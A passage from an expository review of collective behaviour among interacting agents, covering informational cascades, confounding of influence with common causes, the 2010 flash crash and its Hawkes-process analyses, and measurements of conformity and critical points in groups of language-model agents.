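The first two agents both adopt with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2), or 48%, and both reject with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2), or 28%. In the other 24% of cases, the next two agents face the same situation. The group therefore locks onto the wrong answer with probability 0.28/(0.48 + 0.28), or 37%. Agents who ignored one another would each be wrong 40% of the time, so copying hardly helps. If 100 agents revealed their signals and followed the majority signal, they would be wrong about 2% of the time.

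Economists call it an informational cascade when agents ignore their private information in choosing how to act. This differs from the cascades of the previous section because no agent changes its state.

Lock-in is also not a phase transition, because there is no critical accuracy at which groups begin to lock in. The chance of a wrong outcome falls smoothly as signals become more accurate, from nearly 50% when they are very weak to 19% when they are right 75% of the time and 6% when they are right 90% of the time. The effect does not need a large population either, since more than 99.9% of groups have locked in after ten agents.

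Informational cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. After two adoptions, an agent should put the probability that the tool is good at 63%, and the millionth agent has no better evidence than the third. A negative public report that is right only 54% of the time would be enough to make the next agent reject the tool if its own signal is also negative. By contrast, in a well-mixed group with b = 1.5, a common lean that made a lone agent choose the minority side 54% of the time would not overturn the majority. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity based on sanctions or a wish to fit in becomes more robust as more people join, whereas an informational cascade does not.

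Even rare public information therefore helps a lot. With signals that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that the chance of being in the correct cascade after 1,000 agents rises from 81% to 86% with an average of one public signal along the way, and to 98% with ten. The same fragility can make behaviour erratic. The later review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the right answer has a 5% chance of changing after 100 agents have chosen, yet the group's behaviour reverses more than 9% of the time.

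Wrong cascades also depend on agents having few ways to reveal what they know. If agents can choose from a continuous range, their choices usually reveal their signals and no cascade forms. Banerjee's model is an exception because it rewards only an exactly correct choice, so an agent gains nothing by deviating slightly from a predecessor's choice. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) notes that wrong cascades do not form if private signals can be arbitrarily strong. AI agents that exchange their evidence as well as their conclusions might also avoid wrong cascades. But if the agents are copies of one model, their signals may share the same errors, and then all their signals combined provide no more information than 1/r independent signals.

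### Telling the causes apart

It is difficult to separate influence from common causes, a difficulty the economist Charles Manski called the reflection problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. An observer who knew nothing about optics or people could not tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

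More data of the same kind may not show whether agents influence one another. A very large well-mixed group with b = 1.035 and no lean ends up at 66% yes in half of all runs and 34% in the other half. Agents that ignore one another but receive the shared input described earlier give the same totals. More generally, for a well-mixed group with any positive b, independent agents with a suitable, randomly varying common lean would produce every pattern of answers with exactly the same probability, so no number of separate snapshots could distinguish the two populations.

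The problem also arises when we can observe a possible common cause. Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991) considers a linear model in which a person's expected behaviour is β times the group's average behaviour plus γ times some characteristic z. If everyone in a group has the same z, the group's average behaviour is γz/(1 − β), so comparing groups reveals only the ratio γ/(1 − β). A ratio of 2 could mean that γ is 2 and β is 0, so people ignore one another, or that γ is 1 and β is 0.5. Manski also shows that researchers cannot work out from behaviour alone which group people compare themselves with.

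Data on who is linked to whom can also mislead, because similar people tend to form links. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured. Their injuries then change their weight, which makes it look as if one friend influenced the other. Shalizi and Thomas's *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010) shows that separating this effect from influence requires strong assumptions. The same problem would arise with AI agents if those built on the same model were more likely to exchange messages.

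Experiments can separate the causes, since each responds differently to an intervention.

| Intervention | Pull towards conformity | Common cause | Rational imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the links | Agreement falls | No change | Agreement falls |
| Flip one agent | Others shift towards it | No effect on others | Large effect if it chose early, none once the group has locked in |
| Change the shared input | Everyone shifts, by more than a lone agent would | Everyone shifts, by as much as a lone agent would | Even weak public information can end the agreement |

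In the example with 60% signals and a good tool, forcing the first agent to reject instead of adopt lowers a much later agent's chance of adopting from 93% to 19%. In a large well-mixed group, giving agents a false report about the others is a better test of influence than changing one agent's choice.

Such experiments are much easier with AI agents than with people. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) cuts the links between agents in its control condition. After giving an estimate, a model either reads another participant's estimate or is only asked to reconsider. If it changes its estimate without a message from a peer, the change is its own drift. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) uses the order in which a platform started AI portfolio managers each morning. The managers were in groups of 50 and started at most nine at a time, in an order unrelated to their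 earlier returns or activity. This order determined which managers could see a colleague's new post before they acted. The study compares managers who could see the post with those who could not, then subtracts the same comparison for isolated groups to remove the effect of timing. Researchers can also fit the coupling K and the lean h to logged updates. De Nobili did this and found that the models' leans far outweighed their coupling.

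### A common push on agents that influence each other

Real populations can have both a common cause and influence between agents. When the shared lean is small, the two effects multiply, because the susceptibility magnifies the lean. With a shared lean of 0.02, a lone agent says yes 51% of the time, as do agents in a large group with b = 0, but in a large group with b = 0.95 the share rises to 63%. Random individual leans don't produce such a shift because they mostly cancel out in a large group.

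Monoculture can therefore matter even in a population below its critical point. If an update to a shared model slightly shifts every agent's lean, the agents' influence on one another amplifies the shift, even though the update doesn't change K.

### Varied and similar dispositions

Monoculture may also change how abruptly a population responds. The random-field Ising model describes agents with different fixed dispositions. *Hysteresis and hierarchies*, by Sethna, Dahmen and colleagues, uses it to study materials such as magnets, and Bouchaud applies it to opinions, markets and trust.

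In its simplest form, agents decide without noise, so we have to use raw pulls instead of K and h, which are pulls divided by noise. An agent says yes when

f + F + Jm > 0

where f is its personal disposition, F is a push common to all agents, J is the total pull of the others and m is the average state. The dispositions follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ.

As F slowly rises, the agents most inclined towards yes switch first. Each switch increases the pull on every other agent by 2J/N, which may tip those closest to switching. If ρ is the density of dispositions at the point of switching, one switch directly causes 2Jρ others on average, so 2Jρ is the branching ratio. When dispositions vary widely, few agents are about to switch at any moment, so the ratio stays below 1 and the population responds smoothly. The ratio can reach 1 if dispositions are similar, because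 many agents are then about to switch at once.

In a well-mixed population, Sethna and colleagues' formula puts the boundary at σ = 0.80J. (Bouchaud gives the equivalent of σ = 0.40J, but this conflicts with the condition for the critical point in the same paper.) With J = 1 and σ = 1.5, the share saying yes climbs steadily from 39% to 61% as F rises from −0.2 to 0.2. With σ = 0.5, the share is 1% at F = −0.2 and only 14% at F = 0.18, then jumps to 99% at F = 0.19. If F then decreases, the population does not jump back until F falls below about −0.18.

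The effect also occurs outside well-mixed populations. On a three-dimensional grid, Sethna and colleagues estimated that a large jump occurs when σ is below 2.21 times the pull of a single neighbour. In *Disorder-Induced Critical Phenomena in Hysteresis*, Perković, Dahmen and Sethna later simulated grids with up to a billion units and again found jumps when dispositions varied little and smooth responses when they varied a lot.

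Replacing varied agents with similar ones can therefore make a gradual response abrupt, even if the agents influence one another no more than before. Bouchaud concludes that stability requires diversity. But copies of a single model may still differ in their dispositions, because they may have different instructions, roles and information. Noise also smooths the response, so even with identical dispositions there is no jump if b is below 1. The studies of correlated errors measure neither σ nor J, so we can't tell from them which side of the boundary a population of AI agents would be on.

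An abrupt change does not prove that agents influence one another either. If J is zero and σ is 0.01, nearly all agents switch as F rises from −0.03 to 0.03 because their thresholds are almost the same. These agents switch back when F returns to −0.03. Agents that switched together because they influenced one another may not switch back until F falls much further.

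## Flash crashes and feedback in automated trading

Exchanges record every trade, and programs have done much of the trading since the 2000s, so market records are unusually good data on how automated agents react to one another. A flash crash is a fall in prices that takes minutes or less and mostly reverses soon after. The best-studied one hit US markets on 6 May 2010.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

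The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on a single exchange. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated it jointly. According to MarketWatch's summary of their findings, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), investors were already nervous about Greece's debts, and standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

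At 2:32 a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, but the program took about twenty minutes.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, competing with the mutual fund's program for buyers. The price fell by 3% in those four minutes. The fast traders then began passing contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only 200.

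The price dropped a further 1.7% in those seconds, and standing offers to buy fell to $58 million. In the morning, an order to sell 2,000 contracts would have used up less than 2% of these offers, but by 2:45:28 it would have been nearly twice their total.

At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall and more than that during the recovery.

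A second crisis hit individual shares at about 2:45. Many firms' trading programs had paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and some firms then withdrew from the market. Some sell orders had no real buyers and were filled at a penny, against placeholder quotes that market makers had posted only because they were required to quote. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. But more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

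### The dispute over causes

The mutual fund's program was part of a feedback loop, because the fast traders raised the volume and the program sold more when volume rose. Suppose each contract it sold caused k further contracts to change hands within a minute. The program would then sell 0.09 × (1 + k) more contracts in the next minute, so the loop could sustain itself only if k exceeded about 10. But when a seller accounts for 9% of the volume, others trade only about ten contracts for each one it sells, so practically all other trading would have had to be a response to the program. The loop therefore probably amplified the selling but couldn't sustain it alone.

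CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected to the focus on this order because its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. Volume is a poor measure of the order's effect, though, because contracts that fast traders pass back and forth add to it without absorbing any selling. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those building positions bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts in that period, more than the gap of about 30,000 between those sales and purchases.

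In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. They classified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders and found that their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on the day of the crash or the three days before it. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000. The two groups could not have absorbed a gap of 30,000 contracts without behaving very differently from usual.

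The second-by-second relation between fast traders' purchases and price changes was statistically the same during the fall as on the previous three days, although it changed for the slower intermediaries. Fast traders also tended to trade in the direction in which the price was about to move. On the earlier days they made 34% of aggressive sales (those that accept a standing offer to buy), but 55% of the last ones before the best offer to buy fell. A market can thus change abruptly while its most active agents follow the same rule as before. We don't need a critical point to explain this, because an unusually large order had arrived in a market with limited capacity to hold contracts.

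Researchers have proposed other contributing causes. Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who argue that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but his conviction does not establish how much of the fall he caused.

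### Similar positions sold together

The hedge-fund losses of August 2007 developed over days instead of minutes. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and sells short the best-performing ones. It lost 1.16% on 7 August, 2.83% on the 8th and 2.86% on the 9th, then gained 5.92% on the 10th. Funds that had borrowed to enlarge their positions would have lost several times as much.

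Khandani and Lo inferred that the losses came from the hurried sale of similar portfolios, which also pushed up the prices of shares that other funds had sold short. The rebound supports this explanation, because losses caused by bad news about the companies would not normally have reversed within a day. The losses therefore had a common cause, the funds' similar strategies, but also spread between funds through prices.

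When a trader's collateral runs short on a cryptocurrency exchange, the exchange's program automatically closes the position, and this forced sale can move the price enough to trigger more forced sales. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within about a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. The initial shock came from outside the market, so the episode is evidence of amplification rather than of a spontaneous crash.

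### Measuring feedback from the timing of events

Most trading data don't identify the traders. Researchers have therefore tried to infer feedback from the way price changes cluster in time. The usual tool is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971 and seismologists use for aftershocks. Each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

rate at time t = μ + sum over past events i of φ(t − tᵢ)

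Here μ is the background rate of events that arrive from outside, tᵢ is the time of event i, and φ(s) is how much an event raises the rate s seconds later. The area under φ is the branching ratio R. For example, if an event initially raises the rate by 0.7 events per second and the increase shrinks by a factor of e every second, R is 0.7. The average rate is μ/(1 − R), and R is also the share of events triggered by earlier events.

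*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) simulates such processes with an average of two events per second. The events look almost independent at R = 0.3, but at R = 0.9 they come in bursts of 20 to 30 events per second, separated by long gaps.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to changes in the E-mini's mid-price, the average of the best offers to buy and to sell. They used windows of 10 to 30 minutes, short enough to treat μ as constant. The branching ratio rose from about 0.3 in 1998–2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They attributed the rise to automated trading and concluded that more than 70% of price changes were by then caused by earlier price changes rather than news.

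They also compared two sharp falls in 2010. On 27 April, after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, R did not change significantly. On 6 May, R rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at the height of the crash.

R can be high even when traders do not influence one another, because a single trader who splits a large order into many small ones also produces a chain of related price changes. The model also does not distinguish price rises from falls, so R measures how price changes cluster, not how far a fall will go.

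### Is the branching ratio close to 1?

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, analysed the same contract and found no rise in the estimated ratio. They used two-month windows and assumed that the effect of an event fades as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential decay. With these choices, the ratio stayed near 1 throughout 1998–2011.

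Hardiman and colleagues argued that the short windows had created the apparent rise. Under their fitted power law, the share of triggered events that come more than T seconds later is about (τ/T)^0.15, where τ is the shortest reaction time. With a τ of one second, 32% of triggered events come more than half an hour later, so a 30-minute window misses them. With a τ of a hundredth of a second, it misses only 16%. A market that merely became faster would therefore seem to have more feedback. To test this, they simulated markets in which R was always 1 but reactions became faster. When they applied the earlier method to the simulated data, they found a rise much like the one Filimonov and Sornette had reported.

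Long windows have the opposite problem, because background activity changes from day to day. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (Hardiman and Bouchaud, 2014) estimates R from the variance of the number of events in a long interval divided by the mean, which equals 1/(1 − R)² if the background is constant. Suppose a market has 10,000 price changes on an average day and none of them triggers any other, but the expected number varies between days with a standard deviation of 20%. The variance is then about 401 times the mean, and the formula gives R = 0.95 although the true value is zero.

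Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, showed that the full fitting method can make the same error. They generated independent events for each day, setting the expected number to the E-mini's number of price changes that day, and fitted the model to two months at a time. The estimates stayed close to 1 for almost all of 1998–2012. The usual test of whether the model fits the data did not detect the problem.

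Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the average pattern of activity within a day, but individual days depart from it. On 18 September 2007, for example, trading jumped after the US central bank surprised investors with its interest-rate decision. Filimonov and Sornette point out that, even with the correction, the method would have counted much of this response to news as feedback.

Later estimates that let the background vary support their criticism. In *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021) found that R was usually far from 1 for both the E-mini and the euro–dollar exchange rate. Treating the background as constant made little difference for windows of up to two hours, but raised the estimate of R by as much as 0.3 for windows of several days.

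A flexible background can also absorb real slow feedback. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, proves that no method can fully avoid this trade-off. Replacing the slowest triggering in the model with outside arrivals changes R but has almost no detectable effect on a finite record. If triggering fades as slowly as Hardiman and colleagues estimated for long delays, halving the worst-case error takes about 19 times as much data, instead of the usual four.

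Some apparent feedback also comes from the way markets report prices. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) examines eight US stocks in 2016–17. Each traded on more than a dozen exchanges, whose quotes reached a central feed with slightly different delays. One price move therefore often appeared as two changes less than a millisecond apart, which a Hawkes model counts as one event triggering another. About half of all recorded changes were the second in such a pair, so the raw branching ratio was roughly 0.5 plus half the true ratio, and a true ratio of 0.4 would appear as 0.7.

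This error doesn't affect the E-mini, which trades in only one place. But it shows that we can't compare branching ratios across markets without checking how each market records an event. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) estimates a ratio of 0.75 for Bitcoin, close to an earlier estimate of 0.8 for one cryptocurrency exchange, but estimates from similar models may share the same biases.

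### Price spikes too fast for people

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. Events that lasted less than about a second were especially numerous, and their sizes were distributed differently from those of slower events. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a transition from a market of people and machines to an all-machine regime, in which crowds of programs follow the same strategy because people are too slow to intervene.

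In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon attributed most of the brief crashes they examined to an order type called an intermarket sweep order. US rules protect only the best quote on each exchange. A trader using a sweep order can take the best quote on every exchange and then continue through worse prices on one of them, even if better prices remain elsewhere. One large order can therefore produce a long run of price moves in the same direction without any reaction from other programs.

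The change at around one second may still be real, since human reaction times limit who can take part in faster events. But a change in behaviour between slow and fast events is not a phase transition in the sense used for interacting agents. To demonstrate one, we would need to show that stronger influence between the programs causes a collective change, and we can't tell how strong that influence is from the timing and size of price spikes.

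### Are crashes phase transitions?

In Rama Cont and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud's simple model, from *Herd behavior and aggregate fluctuations in financial markets* (2000), large price moves come from a critical point. Each pair among N traders is linked with probability c/N. All the traders in a connected cluster make the same random choice to buy, sell or wait, and the price moves in proportion to the difference between buying and selling. When c is well below 1, all clusters are small and their traders' choices largely cancel out. At c = 1 there are clusters of every size, and the chance that a cluster has more than s members falls only as s^(−3/2). When c is above 1, one cluster contains a sizeable share of all traders, so their shared choice can cause a crash or a boom.

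Real price changes also have heavy tails (very large changes are much more common than under a bell curve), but they match the model only loosely. In the model at c = 1, a cluster ten times as large is about 32 times as rare, whereas in stock markets a price move ten times as large is roughly 1,000 times as rare. The model also doesn't explain why c would stay close to 1.

Heavy tails are consistent with a critical point, but they are only weak evidence for one because they can also arise without any influence between traders. Suppose daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% on nine days out of ten and 3% on the tenth. Moves of more than 5% then happen about once in 105 days, roughly fifty times as often as under a single bell curve with the same overall variance.

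The way price jumps develop is better evidence for feedback. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) compares jumps that followed news with jumps that did not. Volatility rose abruptly when there was news, but tended to build up at an accelerating rate before the other jumps. A chain of reactions would produce such a build-up even if the branching ratio were well below 1.

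The 2010 crash also accelerated, from a fall of about 0.75% per minute between 2:41 and 2:44 to nearly 7% per minute in the last seconds before the pause. As offers to buy disappeared, each sale moved the price further, so the branching ratio for price falls may briefly have exceeded 1. But some buyers may have withdrawn for a shared reason, such as fear of bad news they had not yet heard, rather than because others had withdrawn. The E-mini data alone don't separate these possibilities.

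The E-mini recovered after a five-second pause in trading, while the original seller was still selling. This is harder to reconcile with a move into a second stable state, because hysteresis would have kept the price down even after the selling stopped. It looks more like a temporary cascade that ended when buyers had time to respond. The trades at a penny took place at placeholder prices, so they are not in themselves evidence of feedback or a critical point, although feedback helped drive away the real offers.

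Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues tested for a critical point more directly in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016). Critical slowing down makes successive values more strongly correlated, and they looked for this sign in three US and two European share indices before major crashes of the past century. They did not find it, but prices did become more variable. They suggested that the markets were still far from a tipping point when increasingly large random shocks pushed them into a different state.

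Their result is evidence against markets slowly approaching a critical point before the large crashes they studied. It is less conclusive about influence between traders, because traders who notice a predictable pattern in prices can remove it by trading on it for profit. Daily index values also cannot reveal a slowdown that lasts only minutes.

To look for such a short warning, we have to return to the Hawkes estimates. Filimonov and Sornette found that by 2:30 on 6 May, before the steepest part of the fall, the branching ratio had risen above its 95th percentile. But a normal day has 81 of their overlapping windows, so about four would exceed that level on an average day without a crash.

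## Do groups of language-model agents have a critical point?

Market data rarely show who reacted to whom, but researchers can log every exchange between language-model agents. They have used such logs to estimate the coupling K, the lean h and the total coupling b. Two of the most detailed studies, both from 2026, seem to conflict on whether the agents move one another toward agreement or merely share a bias.

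### Groups in which everyone reads everyone

In experiments first posted in 2024, De Marzo and colleagues put copies of one model into a well-mixed group. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, called k and z. At each step, one randomly chosen agent receives a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, then replies with the opinion it supports. The program randomly swaps the two names during the run to cancel any mild preference for one letter.

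For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

P = (1 + tanh(bm)) / 2

where m is the group's average opinion. This is the logistic rule without a lean, so the critical point is at b = 1. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

De Marzo and colleagues also derive a second threshold, for unanimity. When b is large, each agent dissents with probability of about exp(−2b), so a group of N agents has about N × exp(−2b) dissenters at any moment. This number falls below one when b exceeds (ln N)/2, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above this value, the time a group needs to become unanimous grows only with the logarithm of N. Below it, unanimity requires a rare fluctuation, and the waiting time grows exponentially with N.

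A group that does not meet the second threshold can still be highly ordered. With b = 2, a group of 1,000 has about 21 dissenters at any moment, so about 98% of its agents agree.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, b fell as the group grew. It dropped below (ln N)/2 at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size De Marzo and colleagues tested. This critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. They compared the critical sizes with the limit of about 200 that anthropologists give for informal human groups.

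### Why larger groups agreed less

Here the rule that each agent follows changed with the size of the group. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in physics, where a larger system has a sharper transition but each unit still follows the same rule.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with the same prompt on six models, some of them much newer. All six followed a 75% majority every time, however long the list, and differed only when the majority was weak. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even weak majorities at every size, and DeepSeek's b stayed at about 1.9. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, b declined as the list grew. Itkin estimated that groups of GPT-4o agents would lose their consensus at roughly 900 agents, and groups of the other two at roughly 1,600.

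These sizes can't be compared with the earlier ones, because Itkin's critical size is the group size at which b falls to 1, not the size at which unanimity becomes unlikely. Itkin acknowledges that the method overestimates b in small groups.

To find the cause of the decline, Itkin added the number of supporters of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, and the decline disappeared. Itkin concludes that the limit comes from how well an agent perceives a weak majority in a long list. However, GPT-4o also showed no decline when the prompt only asked which opinion was more common. Similarly, De Marzo and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the more common letter 80% of the time on nearly balanced lists of about 500 letters, although it could not coordinate in much smaller groups. The models can apparently count well enough when asked to, but don't reliably do so when asked which opinion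 they support.

In larger populations, a platform that displays vote counts would do the counting for its agents, so the size of the group would no longer limit their coupling.

### Group size and collective bias

Group size can also affect which side wins. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a theory by Ariel Flint and colleagues (PNAS, 2026) that relates group size to basins of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a group reaches a particular outcome.

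Under the equation m = tanh(bm + h), size could matter because larger groups more reliably turn a slight individual preference into a collective one. Suppose b is 1.5 and every agent has a lean, h, of 0.1, which would make a lone agent say yes 55% of the time. A large group that starts above 40% yes ends at about 95% yes, and one that starts below 40% ends mostly at no. If groups start from an even split, chance pushes roughly 6% of groups of 100 below 40%, and they end mostly at no, but this happens to almost no groups of 1,000.

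De Nobili and colleagues studied how agents settle on a shared word. Each agent keeps a list of words. A random speaker sends one of its words to a random listener, and the listener's model outputs yes or no. After a yes, both agents keep only that word, and after a no, the listener adds the word to its list if it isn't already there.

Let π be the chance of a yes when the listener already has the word, and φ the chance when it does not. In the approximation for large well-mixed groups, consensus grows if

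3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

so this experiment has a critical line instead of a critical value of K. Mistral 7B was well inside the region of consensus, with π near 1 and φ at most about 0.15. Phi-3 14B had π of about 0.75 at the lowest sampling temperature and 0.30 at the highest, with φ close to zero. The last combination is slightly on the wrong side of the line, but groups of 150 still agreed, and did so faster than at low temperature. At the lowest temperature, agents had accumulated more than thirty words each and did not reach consensus within 175,000 interactions.

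The prompt's wording, "Do we add w to the list?", makes these rates hard to interpret. An agent that already has the proposed word w could sensibly answer no, so Phi-3's low π may result from answering the question correctly rather than from a tendency to disagree. De Nobili and colleagues accept that other wordings could change both rates.

### Agents that give reasons

El and colleagues studied a setup closer to how people use groups of agents. Their main data cover 9,600 groups of 32 agents, built from GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n, Qwen3.5 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. Each group considered either one of 40 competition mathematics problems with two possible answers or one of 20 political statements that agents could agree or disagree with.

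The agents in a group had different backgrounds. For political questions, each received a profile based on a real survey respondent, and for mathematics, each received the worked solution to a different problem. A fixed network linked each agent to a few others. In the random networks, each link was equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly.

Each run had eight rounds. In each round, every agent answered five times, and the majority answer became its state. The agent then wrote two sentences defending that majority answer. Its neighbours saw the message in either a list of sources they "tend to agree with" or a list of sources they "tend to disagree with". Agents were instructed to answer immediately, without reasoning.

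Groups usually began with weak opinions and moved towards strong ones, and most moved towards consensus. But with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, 11–12% of groups lost or reversed their first majority.

El and colleagues predicted each agent's next state using the logistic rule with three couplings: one for any link, one for the extra effect of a friendly link and one for the extra effect of an unfriendly link. The agent's lean depended on its profile and the question. They grouped predictions by whether the agent switched or stayed and by which of the two answers was involved, then averaged the accuracies of the four groups. Predicting that every agent repeats its last answer therefore scores exactly 50%. The table shows the range of scores across models and question types, on questions not used to fit the rule.

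| Prediction rule | Next round | All rounds from the first answers |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 53–65% |
| Lean only | 45–61% | 45–61% |
| Lean and group average | 54–74% | 55–68% |
| Lean and one coupling | 50–78% | 48–69% |
| Lean and three couplings | 75–86% | 61–77% |

The rule with three couplings clearly predicts the next round best, but its advantage shrinks over a whole run. Some of that shrinkage is unavoidable, because four runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently.

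The rule also worked for networks of other shapes. El and colleagues also tested it on a mix of 32 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its next-round predictions were 82% accurate on political questions and 80% accurate on mathematics. But for whole runs on mathematics, a simpler rule based on the group average was more accurate, at 71% against 67%. This test used the same network for fitting and prediction, so it is weaker evidence about networks than the main study.

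### Better mathematics and a drift to the right

Discussion improved the groups' answers to mathematics problems. For all four models, more groups switched from the wrong answer to the right one than the reverse. The fitted couplings suggest this happened because a friendly neighbour with the right answer had more influence than one with the wrong answer, by about 10% for GPT-4o-mini. Conformity alone would have strengthened right and wrong majorities equally, so the content of the messages probably mattered.

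On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right. The share of groups with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini, while Llama stayed near 53%. Agreeing was the left-wing answer to half of the statements El and colleagues used and the right-wing answer to the other half, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the drift.

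Gemma's drift looks like agents amplifying a lean they already shared. That doesn't seem to explain GPT-4o-mini's drift, because its groups began mostly on the left and conformity should have kept them there. Right-leaning messages may have been more persuasive to this model.

Llama also had a bias unrelated to content. In the mathematics runs, one of the two answer labels was correct half the time, but the share of Llama groups favouring it fell from 39% to 16%.

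### Below the critical temperature

El and colleagues divided the agent's total pull, including its lean, by a temperature T, so that T = 1 gives the rule as fitted. They simulated the rule for 500 rounds at each of 41 temperatures and measured how much the size of m varied over time. The average location of the peak in this variation was above T = 1 for every combination of model and question type, so they concluded that the groups were on the ordered side of the transition.

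A peak like this can appear even when agents don't influence one another. For 32 agents who lean toward the same answer but ignore each other, N times the variance of |m| is close to zero at low temperature, because they all give the same answer. It rises to about 0.8 as the answers become more random, then falls to about 0.4 at high temperature, where m fluctuates around zero and |m| is the same for equal swings in either direction. To show that influence causes a peak, we need the peak's height, its growth with group size, or the couplings themselves.

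### Identical agents on a grid

De Nobili measured both the couplings and the growth of the peak on the square grids of identical agents described at the start. The agents saw only their neighbours' yes-or-no answers, without names, messages or reasons. The study covered Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B at sampling temperatures from 0.05 to about 3.2, and required about a billion model calls.

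Language models tend to prefer "yes" to "no". As a control, De Nobili swapped the two words in the prompts and records of half the runs. The swapped runs roughly mirrored the others for Llama and Phi, but not for Mistral, where m was near 1 with the normal labels and only about −0.5 with the swapped ones. De Nobili attributes this to Mistral's strong lean. But an exact swap should produce mirror images however strong the lean is, because the agents see the same words in both cases. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as their starting states.

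All three models had a peak in susceptibility that grew as a power of the grid's width. This exponent is 1.75 at the Ising critical point and zero for independent agents.

| Model | Power | Coupling K | Lean h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 | about 0.35 at the lowest temperature | about 2.8 at the same temperature |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.75 | close to 0 | falls from 2.7 to near 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.01 | about 0.1–0.2 | about 1.3 at a temperature of 0.4, then declines slowly |

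Phi's power matches the Ising value exactly, but its agents hardly respond to their neighbours. De Nobili therefore calls the match a coincidence, caused by a lean that disappears within a narrow range of temperatures. A researcher who had measured only the power might have wrongly concluded that the agents had a critical point.

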